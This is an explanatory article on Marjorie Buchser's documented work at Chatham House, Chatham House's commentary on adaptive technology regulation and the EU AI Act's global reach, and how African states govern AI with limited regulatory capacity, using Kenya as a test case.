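# Marjorie Buchser, Chatham House and AI governance in Africa

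## Who is Marjorie Buchser, and what is on record of her work on AI in Africa?

Marjorie Buchser is a technology-policy specialist who set up and ran the Digital Society Initiative, the technology team at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. More recently she has also worked as a consultant for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Much of her work concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. While she was at Chatham House, the institute involved African researchers, former officials and young people in several technology projects, some of them about AI, but her own part in them is much harder to establish. A search by name turns up no paper, talk, panel, roundtable or interview of hers devoted to AI in Africa.

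### Chatham House and how it works

Chatham House is the everyday name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a charity that dates from 1920. Its mission, according to its *Annual Review 2018/19*, is to help governments and societies build a secure, prosperous and just world. The institute holds no opinions of its own. A notice in its research papers makes the authors responsible for what they write, and their colleagues may disagree with them.

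Chatham House publishes its work in several forms. Research papers are the longest, and some have outside funders. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) had anonymous peer reviewers and received funding from Google. Expert comments are short articles on a current question, such as the three-minute *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (Chatham House, 2021). Public events are on the record, and the institute posts recordings or transcripts of many of them.

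Closed roundtables, by contrast, usually run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else attended. People sometimes assume the Rule applies when it does not. At a public Chatham House event on technology and diplomacy in December 2019, Casper Klynge, then Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry, said on stage that he had thought he was speaking under the Rule.

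### Buchser's career and titles

Before joining Chatham House, Buchser worked at the World Economic Forum in Geneva and New York from 2009 to 2015, according to her Chatham House staff profile, *Marjorie Buchser*. She was an associate director and global leadership fellow, led digital innovation projects and managed the Technology Pioneer Programme, the Forum's scheme for promising young technology companies. In 2015 and 2016 she was a senior strategist at Purpose, a social-impact agency, developing campaigns on digital inclusion, climate change and migration. She has a master's degree in comparative and international studies from ETH Zurich and another in political and social sciences from the University of Lausanne. She also advises the Democracy Club, a non-partisan organisation that works on digital tools and transparency in democracy.

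Buchser spoke in 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. Her speaker biography (IGF, 2025) lists nearly a decade at Chatham House, which puts her arrival around 2016, straight after Purpose. According to the biography, she worked on projects for the Director's Office, including a Sustainability Accelerator, and established the institute's first research programme on technology policy. She was the programme's executive director from 2018, and her team's projects covered data flows, AI and the governance of digital platforms. Robin Niblett, then the institute's director, gave a consistent date when he opened the December 2019 event, saying that Chatham House had set up the Initiative about a year and a half earlier and that Buchser ran it.

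An undated OECD directory entry, *Marjorie Buchser*, lists her as head of innovation partnerships and of the Digital Society Initiative, and as an observer in the OECD's network of AI experts. That title must date from the years when she ran the team, so 2018 at the earliest. In June 2024 Krasodomski and colleagues still listed her on the Initiative's staff, without giving a title. By 2025 she was a senior consultant at UNESCO, and IGF listed her Chatham House roles as senior advisor and associate fellow. As of June 2026, Chatham House's own site lists her as a consulting fellow. Such fellowships are usually outside or part-time affiliations, so she has probably stepped back from running the team but kept a connection to it. The date of the handover is unclear. Alex Krasodomski, who edited the 2024 collection, is the current director, according to his Chatham House profile, *Alex Krasodomski*.

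At UNESCO, Buchser is in the section for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. She works with regulators, companies and other groups to put UNESCO's guidelines for digital platforms into practice, focusing particularly on how advanced AI affects free expression and access to information. The guidelines are global, so she may well deal with some African states, but her biography mentions no country or region.

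### What the Digital Society Initiative was for

Niblett said in 2019 that technology had become so interwoven with every area of policy that the institute needed one place to treat it as a subject. Its research teams had dealt with technology for years, each from its own perspective, and the Initiative was meant to capture what they had in common. By 2019 it had already held a series of public events.

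The December 2019 event gives a fair idea of the style. Buchser sat at the front of the audience while a Danish technology ambassador, a British Foreign Office strategist, the Estonian ambassador and a Microsoft manager discussed whether governments could deal with technology firms as diplomats deal with states. Africa came up in passing, when Tiina Intelmann, the Estonian ambassador, mentioned that her country had signed a memorandum with the African Union as part of its work sharing its experience of online public services.

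The team now goes by the name Digital Society Programme, a name already in use by 2025. Its starting point, as set out in Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme*, is that technology governance lags behind the technology, held back by rigid institutions, short-sighted policymaking and a lack of resources, while private companies increasingly set the agenda. The Programme does research and also convenes: it tries to get governments, firms and newer centres of technological power talking candidly to one another. Its research areas are:

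- the governance of AI
- digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments
- international cooperation and competition over technology rules
- the part that companies play
- inclusivity, both in the technology and in the making of policy on it
- data security and data governance, meaning the rules on who may collect, share, move and profit from data
- disinformation

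None of the Programme's areas is regional. Questions about Africa would fit most naturally under inclusivity, or under the Programme's broader concern with the gap between states with technological capacity and those without it.

### Where her name and Africa come close

The 2024 essay collection is the closest thing to a written link between Buchser and AI in Africa. Two of its contributors write on related subjects. Kathleen Siminyu, who researches language technology for African languages, writes about AI that communities build for themselves. Arthur Gwagwa, a human rights lawyer and UNESCO's expert on Zimbabwe for its AI ethics recommendation, writes about colonialism in AI. Gwagwa also sat on the Initiative's Responsible AI Taskforce, so the team had at least one standing connection to African debates on AI. Buchser neither edited the collection nor wrote for it. She is named once, in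 the acknowledgments, where Krasodomski thanks her and two colleagues, Rowan Wilkinson and Isabella Wilkinson, for their "support and expertise". That could mean suggesting authors, reading drafts or handling invoices. It shows that she helped produce the book, but it is not grounds for crediting her with Siminyu's or Gwagwa's arguments.

Buchser's team would have been an obvious source of advice for the 2022 Common Futures Conversations on responsible technology, but nothing published shows that she or the team took part. Chatham House began Common Futures Conversations as a centenary project to bring young people from Africa and Europe into policy debates. Members spend about two months on a topic with help from specialists, then present proposals to decision-makers. In June and July 2022 they discussed technology governance, rights on the internet and social media, and they presented their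 proposals to an online panel on 27 July. Chatham House's announcement, *Common Futures Conversations* (2022), starts from the growth of technology start-ups in Kenya and Lagos and the difficulty governments have in keeping up, which was also a theme of the Initiative's. It names no speakers or organisers.

A second round, on AI, ended with a webinar in late 2023, for which Chatham House published a transcript. Nada Mohamed, a project member and policy researcher from Egypt, chaired it. The guests were Rooba Moorghen, formerly the top civil servant in Mauritius's technology ministry; Dragoş Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament; and Kristel Kriisa, who managed AI projects for the Estonian government. Buchser was not the chair, a guest or a presenter.

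The proposals themselves deserve a record, since they are among the few places where young Africans' own ideas about AI policy went out under the institute's name:

- Ekow Adu-Mensah, from Ghana, and Heather Searle, from the UK, wanted AI development spread beyond the big powers and firms. Searle argued that communities have the ability to make AI work for them and lack only the resources. Adu-Mensah called for a global regulator that would make large technology companies report on diversity in their generative AI work, for partnerships between those companies and start-ups in sub-Saharan Africa, and for a regular world conference on AI regulation modelled on the UN climate talks.
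- Nosipho Dube, from South Africa, proposed that her country's foreign ministry work with writers and artists, using generative AI, to teach young people about the South Africans who shaped its diplomacy.
- Deme Christofi, from the UK, proposed an international body to regulate AI in war, with regular reviews of new risks.

In reply to the first proposal, Moorghen said that countries are at such different stages that each should first assess its own readiness, with help from regional blocs such as the Southern African Development Community. Donors would know what to pay for only after these assessments, she said. An audience member asked who would finance the gaps they uncovered. Moorghen suggested that perhaps the big corporations could, but the connection faltered and the session ended without a fuller answer.

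The remaining evidence is weaker. In 2025 Buchser spoke for UNESCO in an IGF session on disinformation for parliamentarians. The moderator's introductions in IGF's *Digital deceit* (2025) place her on the same panel as Abdelouahab Yagoubi, an Algerian parliamentarian and rapporteur on AI. Sharing a panel with him does not amount to work on Africa, though the session transcript is a likely place to find any passing remark she may have made in public about an African case. Chatham House's listing of past technology events includes a conversation with Wamkele Mene, the secretary-general of the African Continental Free Trade Area's secretariat, and a discussion of how people apply and misapply AI. The listing gives only titles and topics, not chairs or organisers, so it does not show whether she was involved in either event.

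Buchser's speaker biographies cover topics from data flows to climate campaigns but don't mention Africa. Because such biographies are meant to advertise expertise, the omission is some evidence that Africa was never a main part of her work. It is weaker evidence that she did nothing there, because a short biography leaves out most of a career, and the head of a research team works largely on material published under other people's names.

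### Chairs, organisers and closed rooms

If a programme turned up listing Buchser as chair or organiser of an event on AI in Africa, it would show that she, her employer or a funder thought the subject worth discussing, but it would be little evidence of her own views. A chair's job is to get other people talking, often by putting to them a view that the chair may not hold. In December 2019, for example, Niblett asked Klynge whether Denmark's post in Silicon Valley was a stopgap until governments caught up, or whether technology companies were a new kind of power. His question doesn't show which view he held. In 2023, Mohamed told her audience "I don't know anything about AI" before handing over to the guests.

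Organisers' views are even harder to infer. Kriisa told the same webinar that trying to regulate everything was "a bit of a mission impossible", and Christofi later asked for a new international regulator. The organisers did not endorse either speaker by putting both on the programme.

Closed roundtables may not leave even a public programme. *Reflections on building more inclusive global governance* (Chatham House, 2021) drew on six of them, held between February and July 2020, including one about digital governance. Chatham House said it used the Chatham House Rule to encourage frank exchange. An annex lists participants' 22 countries, of which only Ghana and South Africa are African. It doesn't name the participants, so a reader cannot tell whether Ghana was represented by a minister or a campaigner, for example, or at which of the six roundtables.

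The project drew on the expertise of several teams, including the Digital Society Initiative, which Buchser was running at the time. She may have sat in on the digital session or chosen some of the guests, but Laurie Dundon, the consultant who drafted the paper, acknowledged the research colleagues who took part only as a group. One participant counted 23 major regimes that interact in the governance of cyberspace, and another put the number of separate processes on internet and digital policy above 1,000. The paper also argues that few developing countries have the government capacity to lead international campaigns, and that lending them expertise would make global rule-making more representative. None of these points is attributed to a named person, so any or none of them could have come from Buchser. If she had spent years pressing for African governments to have a larger say, but only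 in meetings like these, the public record would probably not show it.

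## What do the Chatham House comments on regulating technology argue?

Two short expert comments illustrate how people at Chatham House thought about regulating technology in Buchser's time there. The first, from April 2021, urges governments to anticipate new technology instead of reacting to it. The second, *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024), considers whether other countries will follow Europe's law on artificial intelligence. Neither mentions Africa, though both arguments have consequences for African governments and firms.

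### Who wrote them

Buchser may have written or co-written either comment, but this is unconfirmed. Wired-Gov, a British site for public-sector news, reprinted the openings of Chatham House's 2021 and 2024 comments without naming an author for either. Buchser's staff profile lists no publications, and neither do the profiles of Harriet Moynihan and Krasodomski, two colleagues whose work fits the subjects. Moynihan is an international lawyer who was a senior research fellow at the institute in 2020–21 and regularly writes about regulating social media and AI, according to Chatham House's *Harriet Moynihan*. Krasodomski directs the Digital Society Programme. Relevant work is not evidence of authorship, so it is safest to credit both arguments to Chatham House as publisher.

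### The 2021 comment: anticipating technology

Chatham House began with the pacing problem, the growing gap between the speed of technical change and that of law and oversight. It took the idea from Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, and "The Pacing Problem" is also the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The public adopts new products quickly while politicians move slowly, so a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

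Regulators also know much less than the firms they regulate. Private companies increasingly develop the technology, and officials often lack the expertise to judge it. Chatham House gave the example of the algorithms that social media companies use to promote posts. Governments and outside researchers could see little of how these worked, which creates a risk that regulators will write superficial rules that don't address the causes of harm. Digital services also operate across borders, but most laws apply only within one country. A country that legislates by itself, one problem at a time, may have little effect on a platform that operates in dozens of others.

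The proposed remedy was anticipatory governance, meaning regulation designed to adapt as technology changes, instead of reacting after harm. Elsewhere the term also covers methods of looking ahead. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, lists horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), trend analysis and scenarios. Chatham House had almost nothing on these methods in 2021. Most of its examples were ways to make rules easier to adjust:

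- The EU's proposals for online platforms, including the Digital Services Act, combined binding duties, such as transparency, with codes of conduct. Officials can revise a code more easily than a statute.
- The UK's planned online safety law dealt mainly with companies' procedures, not with particular content. The same duties could therefore extend to new types of content, and could vary with a company's size and reach.
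- France, Norway, the UK and other states were using regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before full rules apply. A sandbox can also narrow the knowledge gap, because the regulator gets to see the product working.

"Adaptive" describes most of this better than "anticipatory", since someone still has to notice a problem before anyone revises the code. The European and British laws were also only proposals in April 2021, so Chatham House could praise their design and the long consultations between officials and technology companies that produced them, but it had no results to cite.

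There is also disagreement about whether flexible, general duties are enough for AI. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) start from the same pacing problem but argue that AI needs its own rules, because general legal principles cannot cope with its opacity, autonomy and systemic risks. But the more closely a law fits one technology, the sooner it may become outdated. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, for example, the text had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and legislators had to add one later.

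Chatham House hoped that new coalitions and greater coherence between national rules would help with the problem of borders. It mentioned the UK's presidency of the G7 and an OECD observatory through which governments share experience of regulating AI. Those hopes have largely not been met. Chatham House's research paper *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* describes Brussels, Beijing, London and Washington as pursuing very different models, with no settled norms and too little leadership from international organisations.

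At the end of the comment, Chatham House acknowledged that not all states have the organisational capacity and institutional depth to run such schemes, or the resources for the consultations that go with them. It called for capacity building in both the theory and practice of anticipatory governance. This passage is the closest either comment comes to describing the situation of many African regulators, and the lack of capacity is a bigger problem for the argument than its place at the end implies. Flexible regulation needs permanent staff who can revise codes, supervise trials and understand what companies send them, and a government without such staff could pass a flexible law and then never update it.

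### The 2024 comment: following Brussels

Chatham House published the second comment on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts substantial duties on high-risk ones in areas like health, education and border control. The comment is about whether the Act would produce a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because firms apply them worldwide or other states copy them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls adoption by firms "de facto" and copying by legislatures "de jure".

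The precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. Chatham House noted that companies such as Meta and Microsoft had updated their services within two years, and called the law's global impact "unquestionable". It was less sure that the law had improved people's privacy much, given the many consent pop-ups that followed.

Chatham House expected the AI Act to influence other countries mostly by setting an example and drawing attention to risks. By labelling certain uses as risky, the EU would draw scrutiny to them everywhere. Its new AI Office might become a model for other countries if it hired highly skilled technical staff, and might coordinate with similar bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute. Chatham House did not expect much from the Office's enforcement powers, and reported that early estimates put its budget at less than half of the £100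 million committed to the British institute. It also hoped that regulatory sandboxes and a willingness to revise the rules would show that a government can regulate AI and still welcome business.

Chatham House gave two reasons for doubt. China was already regulating AI, and was spreading its own technical standards through exports such as autonomous vehicles and digital tutors. Other governments, including those of the UK and US, were putting growth first and might not want to alienate the industry.

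### What has happened to the Act since

The EU has since run into the pacing problem itself. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI. These matter because the law presumes that a system which conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now as follows:

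| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one AI sandbox running |
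| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change. The amendments do show that EU law can adapt, as Chatham House wanted in 2021, but much of that adaptation was a response to the EU's own lateness. EU states have until August 2027 to get one sandbox each running, so poorer states will probably find the model even harder to implement.

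### Have firms taken the Act's standards abroad?

The 2024 comment omits a reason why the GDPR precedent may be a poor guide here. As Crum explains, the Brussels effect requires that firms cannot cheaply separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports Christoph's argument that AI does not meet this condition. Firms rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to maintain a weaker version for other markets. With AI, a firm can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Maintaining two tiers of paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

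The most advanced general-purpose models may be an exception, because safety rules for them could require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for such models already work at this level, so a company that signs the code has good reason to apply them worldwide. If both arguments are right, a user in Lagos might benefit from European safety testing of a chatbot, while a Nigerian bank buying a credit-scoring system might never receive the documents that a European bank would.

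The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. By August 2025, Google had committed to signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and Meta had not, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). That follow-up comment concluded that technology companies may complain but will mostly try to comply. This is a reasonable reading, but companies that comply in Europe will not necessarily apply European standards in Africa.

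There is little direct evidence of adoption. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary but show only "faint traces" of the AI Act. Mistral, a French company, was the only one to cite the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This is limited evidence, because companies are unlikely to discuss compliance with model safety rules in a privacy policy.

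*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, gives a more hopeful figure. It uses Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, most often in the US. But the article doesn't give the number of companies that cite the Act, or the share of the whole sample based outside the EU. If most of the 3,000 are non-European, nearly half would be a low share. The writer also accepts that mentioning a law in a policy doesn't prove that it protects anybody.

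### Have other governments copied it?

Some legislatures have drawn heavily on the Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives Chile as an example. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which covers Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, describes the Act's influence as similar to the GDPR's. It also reports critics' worries that European rules may not suit countries with different economies, social norms and enforcement powers.

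The most detailed evidence, which covers only general-purpose AI, suggests that governments have been readier to address the topics of such regulation than to make binding rules. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 dealt with at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Binding rules could become more common, since Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample, but a Kenyan rule similar to the EU's wouldn't prove that the EU had inspired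 it.

Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong model for AI anyway. AI's risks are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies, and much of the Act consists of procedures whose content regulators still have to work out. Crum expects what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which independent jurisdictions, including the EU, try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. That fits the record to date better than the GDPR comparison does, and it leaves African governments more room to choose. But choosing well also takes expertise, so the concession of 2021 still applies.

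Of the doubts Chatham House raised in 2024, the one about growth has held up well. By August 2025, Chatham House described governments as moving away from hard regulation towards more flexible frameworks. This shift fits a little awkwardly with the 2021 comment, in which flexible codes were meant to work alongside binding law, not replace it. Alex Engler's 2022 forecast has also held up well. He predicted in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that parts of the Act would affect world markets but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard.

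### How the Act can reach African firms

The Act can affect African companies even if no African parliament copies it. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examine how this could happen in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. The law can apply directly where somebody in the EU uses an AI system's output, for example when a European lender relies on a credit score produced in Nairobi. A European customer may also require testing, documentation or audits in a contract, whether or not the Act covers the supplier. A supplier that cannot meet these requirements may lose the business.

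*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) suggests that in a small economy, exporters that have already paid to meet EU rules may lobby the government to impose the same rules on local competitors. This is a prediction about Guatemala, but the same incentive could exist in African countries whose technology firms sell to Europe.

Okoro and Radeljić work from legal texts and hypothetical business cases, so they show how pressure could reach firms but not how many firms are under it. They also overlook the Digital Omnibus and treat important high-risk rules as in force since August 2026. Credit scoring, their leading example, is on the European Commission's list of high-risk uses under the *AI Act*, and the rules for it now start in December 2027. A lender in Nairobi or Lagos with European clients therefore formally has 16 more months to comply, though those clients may well ask for evidence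 sooner as they prepare for the deadline.

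## How do African states govern AI, and do they have the means to do it?

African governments govern AI mostly through national strategies and older laws on data protection, cybercrime and consumer rights. Several have considered AI laws, but the main proposals were still drafts in 2026. Chatham House conceded in 2021 that not every state has the institutions and resources for adaptive regulation, and later evidence from Africa supports this. Even Kenya, which has an unusually detailed plan for AI, lacks much of what such regulation needs.

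### What the African Union asks of its members

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, at a meeting of its Executive Council in Accra. The plan runs from 2025 to 2030. In the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), member states receive five main requests:

- write a national AI strategy and set up ways to govern AI
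- train AI specialists and keep them in Africa
- make AI a national priority and raise money for it at home, partly from business
- support AI start-ups and teach young people digital skills
- develop "agile" regulation for the safety and security risks of advanced AI

The last request is close to what Chatham House called anticipatory governance. The AU also proposes regulatory sandboxes, public registers of AI systems in use, model laws for states to adapt, and independent national bodies to enforce standards and give people redress. Its most ambitious idea is a regional ethics board to review research groups' plans for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. Most developers of such systems are outside Africa, so the board might receive few applications.

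None of this is binding. The Strategy is not a treaty, and the Executive Council only "requested" that governments support it. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, point out that the Council also asked governments at the time to promote African positions in the UN's negotiations on a Global Digital Compact and in other global talks on AI. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the AU Commission, told the Council that the Strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU mainly wanted a common position to take to the UN rather than a set of regional rules.

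The timetable supports them. AU ministers first asked for a working group on AI in 2019, but the drafters did most of their work between April and July 2024, just before the UN summit that September. Still, ministries can use the text as a template whatever its drafters intended, and the AU tells governments to align their national strategies with it.

A treaty would have more legal force but might not have more effect. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014. According to Yilma and Wodajo, member states avoided ratifying it for ten years and modelled their own laws on European instruments.

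### How many national strategies are there?

About 15 to 17 African states have adopted a national AI strategy. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan organisation that works on law and technology, published an index of AI governance in all 54 African states in mid-2026. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* puts the number of adopted strategies at about 15, with 24 more states drafting one.

The table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which covers the period to April 2026, has 18 entries for adopted strategies. These represent 17 countries, because Zimbabwe appears twice, or 16 without Lesotho, which is also listed as still developing a strategy.

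Adhere's *Africa needs strong AI governance framework to harness technology* gives another figure, "at least 16". That number may date from Kenya's launch in March 2025, since The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes Kenya as the 16th African country to adopt a national AI policy.

Counts differ for at least three reasons:

- **Type of document.** The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found twelve strategies and three policies, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*. Someone who counts only strategies gets 12, and someone who counts both gets 15.
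- **Stage.** A government may draft, launch and formally approve a strategy in different years. Yilma and Wodajo date Algeria's to 2021, for example, and the OECD dates it to 2024.
- **Age of the count.** Gabon was finalising its strategy in late November 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, so the total will probably rise again soon.

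### Strategies and laws

An AI strategy sets out what a government wants to do, but unlike a law, it cannot create duties for companies, powers for a regulator or penalties. Yilma and Wodajo call African states' reliance on strategies "strategy as governance", and argue that these states will settle for less than other regions unless firmer arrangements follow.

They don't object to states starting with a strategy, but they complain that most African states have stopped there. The EU started with one in 2018, six years before it passed the AI Act, and Ethiopia's government describes its 2024 AI policy as a foundation for later laws. Writing in 2025, they found AI bills only in Ethiopia and Morocco, and Morocco had not written a strategy first. Kenya has since produced a bill too.

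Ethiopia also shows that creating an institution is not enough. Its AI Institute develops and markets AI products, drafts AI policy and regulates private companies' AI research, so it may compete with the firms it supervises.

Yilma and Wodajo also think that the AU left its members without an African model to follow. The Strategy refers them to the EU's AI Act, a Canadian AI act and a UK AI regulation as examples of good practice, but Canada had not enacted its bill and the UK had not formally introduced one. In an analysis that allAfrica (2026) republished, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write that Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills both use the EU's risk categories, which suit countries with well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They want AI laws in Africa, but they want governments to find out first how companies and public services use AI there and who is harmed when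 it goes wrong.

Two reviews suggest that African states find it harder to carry out AI plans than to write them. In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, laws or monitoring to it. Lawyers Hub used 80 indicators for each country and found the same pattern in every part of the continent, with the highest scores for strategy and vision and the lowest for implementation and impact. Documents are easier to score than practice, so neither review can show how well existing regulators do their jobs.

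### Data governance

Data protection laws are the most widespread binding rules that affect AI. They typically limit the grounds on which an organisation may collect personal data, give people rights over their data and set up an authority to investigate complaints. Developers often train AI on personal data, and companies use AI to make decisions about individuals, so the authority can act in some AI cases even in countries without an AI law.

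Okolo (2024), in *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa*, counted 36 AU members with data protection rules, though another version of the abstract gives 38. Both figures are now dated, and the laws vary widely in quality. According to Yilma and Mutung'u, many countries have still not set up the authority their law requires, or have set one up without the resources to enforce the law.

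Enforcement can be difficult even where an authority exists. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study by Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska of Worldcoin, a digital-identity project that collected biometric data in Kenya. The researchers found several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act and problems enforcing its requirements on processing and deleting data.

Differing national laws also make it hard to move data between countries. Someone who wants to train a crop-disease model on records from three countries may have to satisfy three different laws, one of which may require the data to stay in the country. The AU has a Data Policy Framework, which the OECD describes as a set of common principles and recommendations, but governments do not have to follow it. In *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024) found that national agendas did not match the AU's plans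 and that Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique each faced different difficulties. Lawyers Hub describes the framework of ECOWAS, West Africa's economic bloc, as the only binding regional one on the continent.

In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026), Okolo, Abiero and Musoni argue that governments still pay too little attention to how much AI governance and data governance depend on each other. This seems right, because a government that cannot find out what data a lender holds will struggle to check whether the lender's credit-scoring system is fair.

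### What officials discussed in Nairobi

Senior officials from 12 African countries discussed many of these difficulties at a workshop in Nairobi on 10 and 11 March 2026. The OECD ran it with the French development agency and the UK's Foreign Office, and Kenya's technology ministry co-hosted. The main topics were farming, language models and regulation.

The OECD concluded that useful AI tools for farming depend less on the most advanced models than on soil maps, weather records and market data. Farmers also need to get the advice through people they trust, such as agricultural extension workers. Much of the data is not yet digital, and the institutions that hold it are often unwilling or unable to share it. Smallholders can rarely pay for such tools, so governments or donors may have to.

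Egypt and Nigeria have taken different approaches to language models. Egypt developed Karnak, an Arabic model that its civil service already uses to process documents. Nigeria is building Atlas for its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria is concentrating on good data and specialised models because training a frontier model would cost too much.

The OECD advises governments against rushing into a comprehensive AI law. Most governments already have data protection authorities, telecoms regulators and consumer laws, and it may be more practical to strengthen these. Rules should be strictest for high-risk uses, such as healthcare and biometric identification. Unlike copying the EU's AI Act, this approach would let existing regulators apply the rules in their own sectors. They would still need people who can assess AI systems, and the OECD acknowledges that such expertise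 is limited.

The OECD also recommends sandboxes, partly because regulators learn from running them. Chatham House had treated capacity as something a state needs before it can run one. A small first trial might let a state start with limited capacity, but Senegal had not yet opened its planned sandbox, so there were no results there to judge by. It is hard to tell how much of the OECD's advice came from the African participants, because the case study doesn't identify which officials supported which recommendation and the OECD was collecting material for a toolkit in line with its own AI principles.

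### Shortages of staff, power and computing

Lawyers Hub estimates that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only about 3% of its AI talent and under 1% of its data-centre capacity. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* puts the data-centre share at 2%, possibly because it counts buildings rather than capacity. Most of the capacity is in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, so the typical African state has much less than the continental average.

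Kenya is one of the better-equipped countries, but the *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) reports that only 12% of households have fixed broadband. The average home connection speed is 15.4 megabits per second, against a world average of about 102, which puts Kenya 145th. Kenya also lacks the data-centre capacity to train large models. Its electricity is expensive and the supply is inconsistent, which is a problem for AI equipment because a single rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts.

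These shortages affect regulation in different ways. A regulator needs specialists, but not a supercomputer, to investigate a lender. Those specialists can often earn more abroad or by working remotely for foreign companies. Slow connections and unreliable power mainly hold back African developers, which leaves regulators dealing with more products from abroad.

Pooling resources could help smaller states. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Community's ministers had a draft strategy before them in November 2026. The OECD also suggests sharing computing power, technical standards and arrangements for moving data.

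### Kenya as a test case

Kenya launched its AI strategy for 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025. In it, the government promises "agile governance", with flexible rules, rapid policy changes, sandboxes and pilot projects. Chatham House recommended a very similar approach in 2021, so Kenya is a good case for checking whether a state has the expert staff, consultation process, legal powers and budget to carry it out.

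The roadmap acknowledges a shortage of AI professionals, too little advanced training and insufficient money for research. Kenya does have developers, and the University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) describes the country as the leader in developing AI solutions in sub-Saharan Africa. But the government would have to recruit some of them as regulators, in competition with the firms it wants to regulate.

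Kenya is stronger on public consultation, at least formally. In July 2026 the government opened a nationwide consultation on a draft policy for AI and other emerging technologies, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026). Kenyan courts can also strike down laws that Parliament passes without proper consultation. Mzalendo Trust, which monitors Parliament, reviewed at least 26 court cases about how laws were made and found that poor public participation was the most common failing, according to allAfrica's *Poor Public Participation, Senate Exclusion Blamed for Unconstitutional Laws* (2026). The review covered only laws that had been challenged, so it doesn't show how common the failing is overall. It does suggest a conflict with the promise of rapid changes in policy, because Kenya will need to consult properly each time it revises binding AI rules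 or risk losing in court.

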